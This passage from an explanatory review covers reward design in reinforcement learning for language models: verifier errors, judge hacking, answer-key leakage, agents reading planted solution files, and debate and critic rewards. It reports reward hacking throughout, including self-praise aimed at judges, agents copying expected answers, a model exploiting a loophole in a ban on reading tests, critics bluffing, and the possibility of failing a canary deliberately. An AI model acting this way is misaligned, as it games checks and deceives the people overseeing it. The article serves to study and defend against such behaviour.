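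The theorem treats the reference as uncertain given the question, but a fixed dataset usually has only one reference per question. A student can therefore lower its training loss by memorising the question-reference pairs. This makes a falling training loss poor evidence of better reasoning, though it doesn't refute the theorem.

Yang and colleagues keep the teacher but limit its influence. A check of the final answer determines whether training makes a response more or less likely, and the teacher only adjusts how strongly the update affects each token, by at most 20% either way. For Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images and text, average accuracy on five visual reasoning benchmarks was 51.5 before training, 52.5 after self-distillation, 53.9 after ordinary GRPO and 56.2 after the new method.

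Hübotter and colleagues, by contrast, want the policy to learn from the information given to the teacher. Their method, SDPO, runs the student's attempt and gives the teacher the resulting feedback, such as an error message or a failed test. The teacher then recomputes the probability of each token in that attempt, without writing a new answer. Training makes the student less likely to produce the tokens that the feedback made less probable. On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of programming contest problems, Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% accuracy with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final result with a quarter as many generated answers.

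Yang's theorem covers SDPO too, since the teacher again has information that the student lacks. The cases differ in how much of that information the student could have worked out. If an error message reports a division by zero, the student could have found the mistake by reading its own code, and it can learn to check for zero in future. But it can't learn to infer from a new question that some unseen solution uses nine data points. In an intermediate example from Hübotter and colleagues, a user asks for all the numbers from 1 to $n$, and the feedback is to leave out $n$. If the policy learns to do this, it has learned a convention that helps when later users mean the same thing and causes errors when they don't.

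Absorbing a signal is desirable when the lesson also holds for new prompts and the policy will have the information it needs to apply it. The feedback must also be correct. SDPO can use a language model's assessment as feedback. If that assessment is flawed, distilling it token by token could teach the flaw faster than a single score would. Messages from an incomplete test suite could likewise teach the policy what the suite covers.

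The published results don't yet establish how widely SDPO helps. When an environment returns only a score, SDPO shows the teacher a successful attempt from the same group. This version averaged 70.2% against GRPO's 66.6% on Hübotter and colleagues' science and tool-use tasks, but 52.7% on Yang and colleagues' visual reasoning tasks, slightly below GRPO. The two studies used different models and tasks, and neither comparison used the error messages that give SDPO its main advantage.

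### Accurate checks that miss the point

A check based on real outside information can always be accurate and still teach the policy nothing about the quality the developer wants. Arunkumar and colleagues showed this in a setting where they could compute the right score exactly. They wrote access rules that allow or block an action according to ten features, such as the user's role and the type of data. These features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can try them all and list every minimal set of features that determines a given decision. The policy states the decision and explains it, and its true score depends on whether it cites the features that matter and leaves out the rest.

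Before any training, the researchers tested various checkers on pairs of explanations with known true scores. The *selection error* is how often a checker ranks the worse explanation higher, with a tie counting as half. A checker that used only the decision had a selection error of 0.504, no better than chance. Good and bad explanations usually ended in the same correct decision, so it could not rank them. An answer key for mathematics has the same limitation if the developer cares about the reasoning as well as the result.

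They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on several of these rewards for 150 steps. Its true score at the start was 0.731. Where the table gives two figures, they come from two seeds:

| Training reward | True score after training |
|---|---|
| Exact score | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Decision only | 0.714 |
| Whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Exact score computed with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
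| Exact score with a language model reading the explanations | 0.865 |

With the decision-only reward, every response in the group received the same label in 137 of the 150 steps, so the policy had almost nothing to learn from. The reward for citing enough features did more harm because extra features never lower it, so the policy padded its explanations, in one case citing eight features when three determined the decision. In the run that ended at 0.667, the checker reported 0.940 on the same held-out examples.

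Removing the most important rule changed 10% of all decisions, but the missing rule did little harm because the checker still put most explanations in the right order. Unlike an ordinary judge, the language model in the last row only identified which features an explanation cited, and the exact program did the scoring. When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the padding experiment with other software and models, the policy lost between 0.017 and 0.096 compared with exact training, far less than the original 0.218, so their results support the direction of the effect better than its size.

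Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that developers can't, in general, detect such problems by watching the training run closely. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and the *verifier* is the automatic check.) They assume that the verifier accepts every correct response and some wrong ones, and that the developer has a complete record of the run, including every prompt, response, verdict and weight. Correctness affects training only through the verdicts, so if the verdicts are the same, the record looks the same whether all the accepted responses are right or many of them are wrong. A monitor that relies on the record alone must therefore raise the alarm equally often in both cases.

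We can know that some accepted responses are wrong without knowing which ones. Suppose programs A and B both pass the tests but exactly one of them works. The verdicts are the same either way, so any method that uses them to choose A fails if B is the working program. Moya and colleagues show that for every accepted response, some possibility consistent with the record makes the monitor wrong at least half the time. For the same reason, no adjustment based on the record alone can guarantee fewer accepted errors without risking fewer correct answers.

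These results rule out guarantees but still allow good guesses. A programmer who reads A and B may spot the bug at once by using knowledge of programming that the verdicts don't contain. A language model may have some of that knowledge too, as the coding model in Beigi and colleagues' experiment did.

The harm from accepted errors depends partly on how common they are at the start. In Moya and colleagues' simulations, correctness rose along with reward when 10% of the initially accepted responses were wrong. It rose at first and then fell when 30% were wrong, and fell throughout when 50% were.

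They also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace a string of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with those two right and the rest wrong. After GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

Moya and colleagues addressed this with more outside information. They audited accepted answers for true correctness and adjusted each update to make the errors they found less likely, choosing the adjustment so that the overall acceptance rate would still rise as before. Accuracy reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them. Their theorem assumes that the audits cover all the errors the policy makes. A quarter was probably enough here because the hint repeatedly invited the same kind of error. A policy with many unrelated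 exploits might need far more audits.

### Mixing a hard check with a judge

When a reliable check exists for only some of the data, a developer can combine it with a judge. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, a language model rates each predicted output from 1 to 5 on qualities such as format and factual accuracy, and the average, multiplied by five, gives a score of at most 25. Some tasks also come with a program that tests the prediction and scores it 0 or 25. The Qwen Team combined the ratings and the test results in a ratio of nine to one.

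The policy nevertheless learned to include praise in its predicted outputs. It added phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" and repeated key terms from the judge's instructions. The team credits the rule-based check with countering this, since praise can't change the check's result. They also told the judge to require an exact match wherever the output was predictable, and used strict tags to pass on only the prediction, without the reasoning before it.

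A simple calculation suggests that a 10% check would be a weak defence by itself. If the ratio is applied as weights on a single response, and the judge gives right and wrong predictions the same 15 points, a right prediction earns $0.9 \times 15 + 0.1 \times 25 = 16$. If self-praise adds 3 points to the judge's score, a wrong prediction with self-praise earns $0.9 \times 18 = 16.2$, and a right one with self-praise earns the most, 18.7. The check doesn't penalise praise, so the exact matching may have been at least as important. Because the team used these measures together, their stable training doesn't show how much the check contributed.

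The developer could instead count the judge's score only when the check passes. A wrong prediction would then get no reward, however the policy described it. This would work only for tasks that have a check, and the policy could still raise its reward by praising its correct predictions.

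## How a hidden label leaks during training

Praise can't change the result of a check against a hidden answer, but each label from the check depends on the answer and so reveals something about it. A policy trained on enough of these labels may memorize the right answers without learning to work them out. If it can also use files and tools, it may find the answers before it responds.

### Bits per episode

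An episode is one response and its label, and a pass/fail label adds at most one bit. Suppose a key holds the answers to 1,000 questions with four options each. If every option is equally likely, each entry contains 2 bits and the whole key 2,000, so learning all of it takes at least 2,000 episodes on average. A policy that knew nothing about the subject and tried the options in turn would need slightly more. It would find the answer to a question on the first guess a quarter of the time and on the second guess a quarter of the time. Otherwise the third guess would settle which of the last two options is right. The average is

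$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 3 = 2.25$$

guesses per question, or 2,250 episodes for the key. GRPO with groups of 16 produces 16,000 episodes in a single pass over the same questions. Even if the policy guesses at random, a group includes the correct option with probability $1 - 0.75^{16}$, or 99%, and the label then marks it as correct.

Open-ended answers leak more slowly. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, the label contains about 10 bits, and a blind guesser needs about 500 attempts on average. But a policy usually guesses better than that, and if 5% of its samples are right, a group of 16 contains the right answer 56% of the time.

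These counts measure how much the labels reveal, and the policy may retain less. It probably has enough capacity to store the whole key. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) cites a measurement of about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models. At that rate, the 2,000-bit key would fit in fewer than 600 parameters. The paper also notes that researchers have not measured in bits how much information reinforcement learning adds to a model.

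Repeated passes over the same questions make memorisation more likely. Suppose the policy starts by choosing each of four options 25% of the time, and each pass multiplies the odds of the rewarded option by 1.5. After five passes the policy gives the right option 72% of the time, and after ten passes 95%. Some of that rise may come from learning the subject, which would help with new questions, and the rest comes from memorising which letter goes with which question. The training reward is the same either way, so the developer has to test the policy on new questions to tell the two apart.

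A policy that memorises an answer key also learns any errors in it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that repeatedly rewrote an agent's prompt to raise its score on contract reviews. A loading error had flipped some of the human reviewers' decisions, so the agent lost marks for correctly reporting missing tax clauses. The system then deleted the tax rules from the prompt.

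### Repeated scoring against a holdout

Statisticians studied a closely related problem before reinforcement learning on language models became common. A *holdout* is labelled data that an analyst keeps out of training to estimate accuracy. The estimate can become too high if the analyst uses earlier results from the holdout to decide what to try next. The study of such feedback is called adaptive data analysis.

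In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) used random data to show how holdout labels can leak. They generated 10,000 training points and 10,000 holdout points, each with 10,000 random attributes, and assigned the labels by coin flip, so no classifier could be more than 50% accurate on new data. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 with the strongest training correlations into a voting classifier. It scored over 63% on the same holdout.

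An attacker can get a similar result from scores alone. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) studied competitions like those on Kaggle, where entrants submit predicted labels and see a score computed from the hidden true labels. Their attacker submits many random lists of labels, keeps those that score at least 50%, and takes a majority vote among them for each label.

For a worked example, take 4,000 hidden yes/no labels and 1,000 random lists. A random list gets 2,000 labels right on average, with a standard deviation of about 32. The lists in the upper half average about 2,025, so each is right about a given label 50.6% of the time. A single vote like that is almost worthless, but the attacker has about 500 of them. Their majority is right with probability

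$$\Phi\!\left(2 \times 0.0063 \times \sqrt{500}\right) \approx \Phi(0.28) \approx 61\%$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 4,000 random lists the figure would be about 71%, because the gain over 50% grows roughly as $\sqrt{k/n}$ for $k$ submissions and $n$ labels.

In Blum and Hardt's simulation, 4,000 of 12,000 labels determined the public score, and the attacker didn't need to know which ones. The attacker's final list was right on about half of the other 8,000, as any random list would be. The attack uses only whether each score was above or below 50%, so replacing the score with a pass/fail mark at 50% would not stop it.

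The defences limit how much the replies reveal. If all the replies so far fit into $b$ bits, there are at most $2^b$ different histories the analyst could have seen. Dwork and colleagues prove that this raises the chance of a misleading result by a factor of at most $2^b$. With 4,000 labels, a test chosen in advance has at most about a $4 \times 10^{-9}$ chance of being off by more than five percentage points. After 20 one-bit replies, the limit on that chance is 0.4%. After 28, it exceeds 100% and no longer guarantees anything, though the result may still be accurate.

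Thresholdout is Dwork and colleagues' method for reusing a holdout set. When an analyst asks for a classifier's accuracy, it compares the accuracy on the training set with that on the holdout. If the two are close, it returns the training figure, so the analyst learns only that they are close. If they differ by more than a noisy threshold, it returns the holdout figure with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. With a threshold of four percentage points, this prevented the analyst in the coin-flip experiment from overfitting the holdout.

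Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, releases a new score only when a submission beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. Among 1,000 random lists, only about seven would set a new record on average, so the attacker learns something useful from about seven lists instead of 500. The Ladder also rounds the scores it releases, but rounding alone is a weak defence unless it is coarse. For 4,000 labels, the attack still works when the rounding step is below about 1.6 percentage points, and Kaggle's step at the time was 0.001 points. On 1,785 real submissions to a photo-quality competition, the Ladder's ranking was almost the same as Kaggle's, so the restriction would have had little effect on honest entrants.

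*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) points out that an entrant can defeat the Ladder by opening a new account for each submission, and that guaranteeing an error of one percentage point takes about a million labels. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack that needs only unlimited submissions. The attacker adds one feature at a time and uses each released improvement to see which feature helped. Thresholdout can answer a very large number of harmless queries, but according to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of overfitted queries it can handle grows only with the square of the holdout's size. Kaggle's main defence was to restrict how often entrants could submit.

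### What carries over to reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is adaptive in the same sense, because each update depends on earlier labels and changes the responses that are scored next. The guarantees hold for any way of choosing the next submission, so they apply even to a policy that was not designed to attack the key.

A training label reveals much more than a leaderboard score because it usually concerns a single question, while a leaderboard score adds up thousands of hidden labels. Seeing 1,000 leaderboard scores raised the attacker's accuracy from 50% to about 61%. With 2,250 training labels, an attacker can recover the full answer key for 1,000 four-option questions.

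The defences also conflict with the purpose of training. In a competition, entrants learn mainly from separate training data and use the holdout to check their progress, so the organiser can withhold most of the replies. A policy, however, learns from the labels themselves. If the grader repeated an old score for most responses, most groups would have equal labels and zero advantages. Adding noise would make the policy slower to memorise the key, but also slower to learn the subject, and a policy that sees the same question many times can average the noise out.

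The theorems are also limited to accidents of sampling, such as a random list that happens to match a particular 4,000 labels. They don't protect against a judge that makes the same mistake on every question. Using new questions won't keep the policy from learning that mistake, because training stores the average label for each kind of response in the policy's weights, as the implicit-reward identity showed.

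The theory applies most directly to the questions a developer uses for auditing. Dwork and colleagues list checking a stopping condition among the ways analysts overuse a holdout, and a developer does this by stopping training when held-out accuracy peaks. Suppose 200 checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 50%, and the developer tests each on the same 100 questions. If their errors were independent, the best checkpoint would score about 64%. Checkpoints from one run make many of the same errors, so the real bias would be smaller. The developer can follow the Ladder's rule and prefer a new checkpoint only when it beats the best earlier one by more than the noise, and can keep a second set of questions for the final measurement.

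Wahi's system similarly fixed a set of held-out cases at the start and hid them from the components that diagnosed failures and rewrote the prompt. The program coordinating the run recorded only the overall pass rate on these cases. On the largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on 81 training cases and 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases, which suggests the improvement was mostly real. Most other held-out sets had four to eight cases, so a single case changed the pass rate by 12 to 25 points.

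### Reading the answers directly

An agent that can open files may be able to read the answer key instead of inferring it from labels. In Wahi's early runs, contract-review agents worked in folders that still held results from previous evaluations, including the expected answers. The agents listed the files, opened the old results and copied out the expected text. They passed all 47 cases in one suite, compared with 68.1% in a clean environment without tools. The same thing happened in six suites, where the clean pass rates ranged from 35.3% to 88.9%.

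The agents revealed their copying by passing a badly written case. The expected answer was that a full stop in a standard preamble was a fatal compliance violation, a conclusion no honest reviewer would reach. Wahi now plants such "canary" cases deliberately, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation. An agent could still avoid detection by failing the canary on purpose.

A developer could detect memorisation in reinforcement learning by including a few training questions with randomly chosen answers. If accuracy on those questions rises, the policy is memorising labels, because it cannot work out a random answer from the question. The number of these questions should be small, because the policy also learns false answers from them.

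Wahi's system found another shortcut using only the scores, so removing the answer files would not have prevented it. One judge compared the agent's explanations with a reference and gave credit for particular terms. The system changed the prompt so that every explanation began with a standard passage full of those terms. The judge's pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent got no better at finding defects.

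Wahi's report covers one developer's systems, built on a single family of models, and most of the suites had fewer than 20 cases. The systems rewrote prompts rather than training weights. Even so, an optimiser found these shortcuts in only a modest number of attempts, and reinforcement learning makes many more attempts.

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, measured how often models read planted answers. They added a simulated file system to text games such as Wordle, hid the solution in a file, and had the environment flag every read. Three of the twelve models never read the solution in their three-game runs, while Grok 4.1 Fast read it in 56.3% of its runs, the highest share. In further tests, models used the planted shortcuts more often as the games got harder. Models that kept their memory across ten games of Wordle almost always read the file again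 after reading it once.

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, applied the method to 89 realistic tasks at a computer's command line. Each task had a folder named "admin" with the reference solution and the tests, and the environment logged any access to them. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent accessed either:

| Model | No warning | Avoid unintended shortcuts | Avoid an unnamed leak | Don't open solutions or tests | Don't read "admin" |
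|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

The second column is probably the most realistic, since a developer who knew about a leak would close it. The first column is harder to interpret because the note in the folder stated what the files were but, as printed in the paper, didn't forbid reading them. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had matched its program to the reference solution and offered to redo the work without it. Explicit bans worked better but left loopholes. GLM-5.2 ran the scripts in the folder and then reasoned that the instruction only prohibited reading them. The rates are minimums because the log records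 only the planted shortcuts.

Neither study trained models in these environments, but the GRPO formula shows how training could reward copying. If 15 of 16 attempts at a hard task fail and the other succeeds by copying the solution, that attempt gets an advantage of about 3.9, far more than a success on an easy task would get. If every task had GPT-5.6 Sol's 15.9% access rate, about 94% of groups of 16 would include at least one attempt that accessed the files. Harder tasks would give the policy both more occasions to read the answers and a stronger reward for doing so.

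Agents may also seek information about the scoring rule. OpenAI agents broke into the company Hugging Face during an evaluation, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scorer worked.

### Fresh prompts and changing criteria

The most direct way to keep a policy from memorising the answer key is to use each question only once, so that the label affects training only after the policy has answered. This requires a steady supply of questions with reliable answers, and near-duplicates can still leak labels. A policy that has learned the answer to a problem may repeat it from memory when the same problem appears with the names changed.

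When a judge scores responses against a rubric, the developer can change the criteria instead. Picking them at random from a fixed list offers limited protection. If the judge uses five of 20 criteria at a time, the policy can't predict which five will apply, but it can raise its average score by learning a shortcut for satisfying each of the 20. To prevent this, the developer has to revise the criteria in response to the policy's behavior.

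*RubricEM* (2026) updates the judge's stored criteria during training as the policy's responses reveal new ways to fail. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) adds a similar method to a learned scoring model. A language model periodically checks recent responses for undesirable habits that the scoring model seems to reward, and writes a penalty for each. A judge then applies the penalties to every response. On clinical counselling and creative writing, training on the scoring model alone kept raising its score but eventually lowered results on external benchmarks. With the penalties, training could continue for longer and gave better results. The advantage remained after the researchers retrained the scoring model on the habits they had found.

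A penalty of this kind comes only after the policy has begun to exploit the weakness, and it requires the language model to detect the exploit. The model may fail to do so. Liu and colleagues' gold-standard judge kept giving high scores to refusals based on made-up rules, even after they rewrote the judge's instructions.

Wahi had little success with rewriting a rubric either. The task was to rate the code in 54 software directories, and ratings from the original prompt exactly matched the reference ratings in 46.3% of cases. With four revised rubrics, agreement ranged from 42.6% to 46.3%. Asking for the reasoning before the score, without changing the rubric, raised agreement to 51.9%. Wahi takes this as evidence that structural constraints work better than instructions, but the improvement over the original prompt is three directories. A language model also produced the reference ratings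 for 39 of the 54 directories.

### Retraining the judge

Judges can become less accurate as the answers they grade change, even when no policy is training against them. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained nine judges, one for each combination of three training methods and three base models. Each judge learned to pick the correct answer from a pair of one right and one wrong answer to an olympiad-style maths problem. The answers came from older, weaker models.

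All nine judges were less accurate on answers from newer, stronger models, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Training on the newer answers instead improved all nine, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. The newer answers don't seem to be inherently harder to judge, because eight of the nine judges trained on them did better on newer answers than on older ones. Nobody had trained the answering models to score well with these judges, so a judge used as a reward would probably lose accuracy faster.

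Developers can update an existing judge instead of starting again each time. Singh and colleagues continued training their three DPO-trained judges on newer answers. The drop in accuracy between older and newer answers shrank from 5.5 to 2.9 points for one judge and to less than a point for the other two.

In the same paper, judges were less accurate on questions that had not appeared in their own training data in 17 of 18 comparisons, by up to 10.2 points. New questions keep the policy from memorising answers, but they may also increase the judge's errors, a problem that exact-match checks don't have.

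Retraining the judge also requires correct labels for the policy's latest answers. PRIME got them from answer keys and test suites. For open-ended tasks, they may have to come from people, and the judge would then learn those people's blind spots. To decide when to retrain, a developer could track how well the judge's verdicts agree with the truth on an audited sample. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) measures reward hacking by the decline in that agreement during training.

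Frequent retraining means training the policy against a series of different reward models, which makes it harder for training to converge, according to *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025). The paper also notes that an overly pessimistic reward model underrates good responses, so the policy learns to avoid them.

### Isolating the grader

Developers can prevent agents from reading answer files by keeping the answers and the grading code on a separate machine and running the grader only after the agent has finished. Wahi removed all file access from the agents, which is possible for contract review but not for tasks that require working with files. In those tasks, developers can at least plant files and log access to them to see whether agents look for answers. But penalizing access to these files during training could backfire, because a policy might learn to avoid the planted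 files and keep reading others.

Isolation also has to cover the grader's feedback. A test log containing "expected 41, got 31" reveals the answer in a single episode, while a bare "fail" only rules out 31. The detailed message is more useful for finding mistakes, as the SDPO experiments showed, so the developer has to weigh faster learning against faster leakage. One compromise is to give detailed messages for a set of practice tests and only a pass or fail for the tests that determine the reward.

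OpenAI said in September 2026 that it hides the *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, from its automated graders. The policy then can't use its reasoning to persuade the grader, and it isn't directly rewarded for making that reasoning look good. The grader can still influence the reasoning indirectly, because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer. Baldo and colleagues found that habits rewarded by their scoring model spread to the policy's reasoning, even though the scoring model didn't explicitly score it.

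A grader that sees only the final answer also misses evidence in the reasoning. One of Wahi's agents wrote in its reasoning that it would output the expected text exactly, and such a grader would have found nothing wrong. A separate monitor could read the reasoning and alert the developer without affecting the reward.

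## Labels that depend on an opponent or on other respondents

A monitor outside the reward can warn the developer, but it doesn't change the policy's reward. Developers can also make the reward depend on another model's output, such as an objection to the answer or a separate report on the same question. In the formula $R = g(x,y,Z)$, $Z$ then includes that output. Pleasing the judge is no longer enough to get a high reward, because the other model can respond before the reward is assigned.

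### Debate as a training reward

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training AI systems to argue against each other in front of a judge, with one side winning what the other loses. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, tested a version with a proposer and a critic. The proposer solves a competition-style maths problem, and the critic reads the solution and writes a short objection. A judge reads everything and gives eight independent verdicts on whether the final answer is right. The proposer's reward $r$ is the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic gets $1-r$. For example, six favourable verdicts give the proposer 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

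One policy, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, plays both roles and is trained on the responses from both. Each player first reasons where neither the opponent nor the judge can read it. The judge is a frozen copy of a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. By itself, the judge solved about 67% of the held-out problems, slightly more than the policy could at first, but the policy soon overtook it. According to the researchers' post on *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a developer would keep only the proposer's first answer at deployment.

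For comparison, Kenton and colleagues trained the policy with the same judge and no critic, and with an exact-match check against reference answers:

| Training reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Declined |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% | Stayed roughly level |
| Exact match | 77.3% | Stayed roughly level |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the exact-match check. The researchers considered the third column more important than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

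Without a critic, the policy learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or an opponent. About 90% of its answers contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and its verdicts agreed less and less with the truth. With a critic, the verdicts' agreement with the truth stayed stable for much longer.

The comparison rests on three runs without a critic, four runs with a critic, and one exact-match run. The debate runs also used a learning rate four times lower, and only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions, so some of the delay in hacking may come from slower training. A judge-only run at the same low rate would separate the effect of slower training from that of the critic.

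### Why an opponent with the same weights can help

In debate, the proposer and the critic are the same model, so the critic has no information that the proposer lacks. The policy could in principle predict the critic's objection, and any information from outside its weights comes from the judge. Debate changes the average reward for a wrong answer, taken over the objections the critic might raise. Predicting an objection helps the proposer only if it can write a wrong answer that survives the objection. The argument for debate is that this is difficult, because exposing a flaw is easier than defending it.

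Suppose a judge working alone accepts 95% of right answers and 80% of polished wrong ones. A critic then finds the real error in 70% of the wrong answers, and the judge accepts only 10% of those. The acceptance rate for wrong answers falls to $0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.8 = 31\%$. If the critic's false objections also make the judge reject 15% of the right answers it would have accepted, it still accepts 81% of right answers. The gap between the two acceptance rates grows from 15 percentage points to 50.

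If the critic is equally persuasive against right and wrong answers, and its objections halve both acceptance rates, right answers pass 47.5% of the time and wrong ones 40%. Right answers then lead by 7.5 points, half their lead without a critic.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, expect debates between more capable models to produce more accurate judgments, on the explicit assumption that skill at refuting grows along with skill at arguing. Skill at refuting may not keep up, because a long derivation can be wrong in a way that no brief objection makes clear, even if the critic suspects a mistake somewhere. If such answers go unrefuted more often than simple wrong ones, training will favour them, and the policy will learn to write errors that take a long time to explain.

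Another weakness is that the policy and the critic can share mistakes. If the policy has learned a false theorem as true, the critic has too. The critic will still object, because agreeing brings no reward, but its objection will be no better founded than an objection to a correct answer.

The two sides might also collude. The reward discourages this directly, since whenever the critic concedes a verdict, it loses exactly as much as the proposer gains. But in their post on *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the researchers accept that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try their hardest to win. Models that were already misaligned could cooperate to fool the judge. The researchers therefore propose starting from models that don't yet collude and training them in a way that keeps collusion from being rewarded.

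Kenton and colleagues found that the reward could override instructions. When they told the proposer to give wrong answers, training brought its accuracy back to about the usual peak. When they told the critic to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions, it conceded often at first but rarely by the end of training. But a prompt induces only mild misalignment, and a policy that had learned to deceive in earlier training might be harder to correct.

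### When the benefit of debate shrinks

The critic can also hack the judge. In early runs without a word limit, its objections became much longer, it won almost every debate, and accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues then limited objections to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised any excess. The critic still used bold type and capital letters, and insisted that the judge had to reject the solution. Kenton and colleagues think that training with debate will probably lead to judge hacking by default unless developers restrict the players. The word limit also makes some subtle errors harder to explain, because they need more than 150 words.

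In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained only the critic, using the true answers. It learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict. Getting this judge to accept the truth seems to be harder for the critic than finding it.

Part of that difficulty comes from asking whether the final answer is correct. A solution can contain a faulty step and still end with the right number, so a critic that exposes the step hasn't shown that the answer is wrong, and the judge may have to solve the problem itself.

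The researchers also weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. The critic then began to bluff, often inventing quotations from the solution, and the judge was easily swayed. Debate still did better than the weakened judge alone. Letting the proposer write a rebuttal brought accuracy close to what debate had achieved with the normal judge, although a rebuttal had made no difference with that judge.

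In preliminary runs, replacing the trained critic with a frozen model did no better than having no critic. Asking the judge to pick between two competing solutions led to faster hacking. Giving the judge a second text to read is evidently not enough, and the opponent probably has to keep adapting to the proposer.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for conditions under which a critic helps a judge before any training takes place. They used programming problems and visual puzzles with known answers. In the baseline, the proposer defended its answer unopposed. In the debates, a critic could agree or disagree with it. They scored the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to its handling of right and wrong answers:

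| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Code | +14.0 points (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Code | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) |

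In the first three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. The judge's false-positive rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected about as many right answers as before. In the other two, critic and judge were about equally good at classifying answers, and the judge did much less of its own checking once it had a critic's opinion to summarise. Elasky and colleagues suggest testing in advance whether the critic is the better classifier and whether the judge checks its claims. With only five pairings, the rule is still a hypothesis, and a critic that passes the test before training may later learn to bluff.

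All of these tasks have known answers. For an essay or a policy recommendation, the critic can always find something to dislike, and the judge has less to check the criticism against.

### A critic whose claims a validator checks

In debate, a bluff earns reward whenever the judge believes it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, settle the dispute with an outside check instead. A generator writes, for example, a short biography. A critic names one claim in the text that it expects to be false, and a validator looks the claim up in Wikipedia. If the claim is false, the critic earns 1 and the generator 0; if it is true, the rewards are reversed. The critic must also say which sentence contains the claim, and the validator confirms that it is there, so the critic gains nothing by inventing a quotation.

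Let $V(x,y,c)$ be 1 if response $y$ passes check $c$ and 0 if it fails. A response is fully correct only if it passes every check in the set $C(x)$ of requirements for the prompt, which means that the lowest result is 1:

$$\min_{c \in C(x)} V(x,y,c) = 1$$

A perfect critic would always pick a failing check if there was one, so running that one check would show whether any of them would fail. An eight-sentence biography contains about 30 facts. If one is false, checking a single fact at random finds it about 3% of the time. A good critic could find it far more often, and it can change which facts it picks as the generator's mistakes change.

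Wu and colleagues used RLAC to train Qwen3-8B on biographies of 120 people and tested it on 50 others. The share of its facts that Wikipedia supported rose from 65.3% to 88.9%. Training that checked every fact reached 86.7% and used 439,000 validator calls, compared with 77,000 for RLAC. Training with a fixed reward model reached 72.3%.

They then removed parts of the method in runs with the smaller Qwen3-4B, which helps to show where the gain comes from:

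| Training | Correct facts per biography | Incorrect facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Random labels in place of the validator | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |
| Validator with a frozen critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Validator with a trained critic | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |

Without real verdicts from the validator, the model doesn't improve at all. With them, even a frozen critic yields a slightly higher share of correct facts than the full method. The first column shows what training the critic adds. Against a frozen critic, the generator learned to avoid errors by saying less, whereas against the trained critic it produced almost four more correct facts and only one more error.

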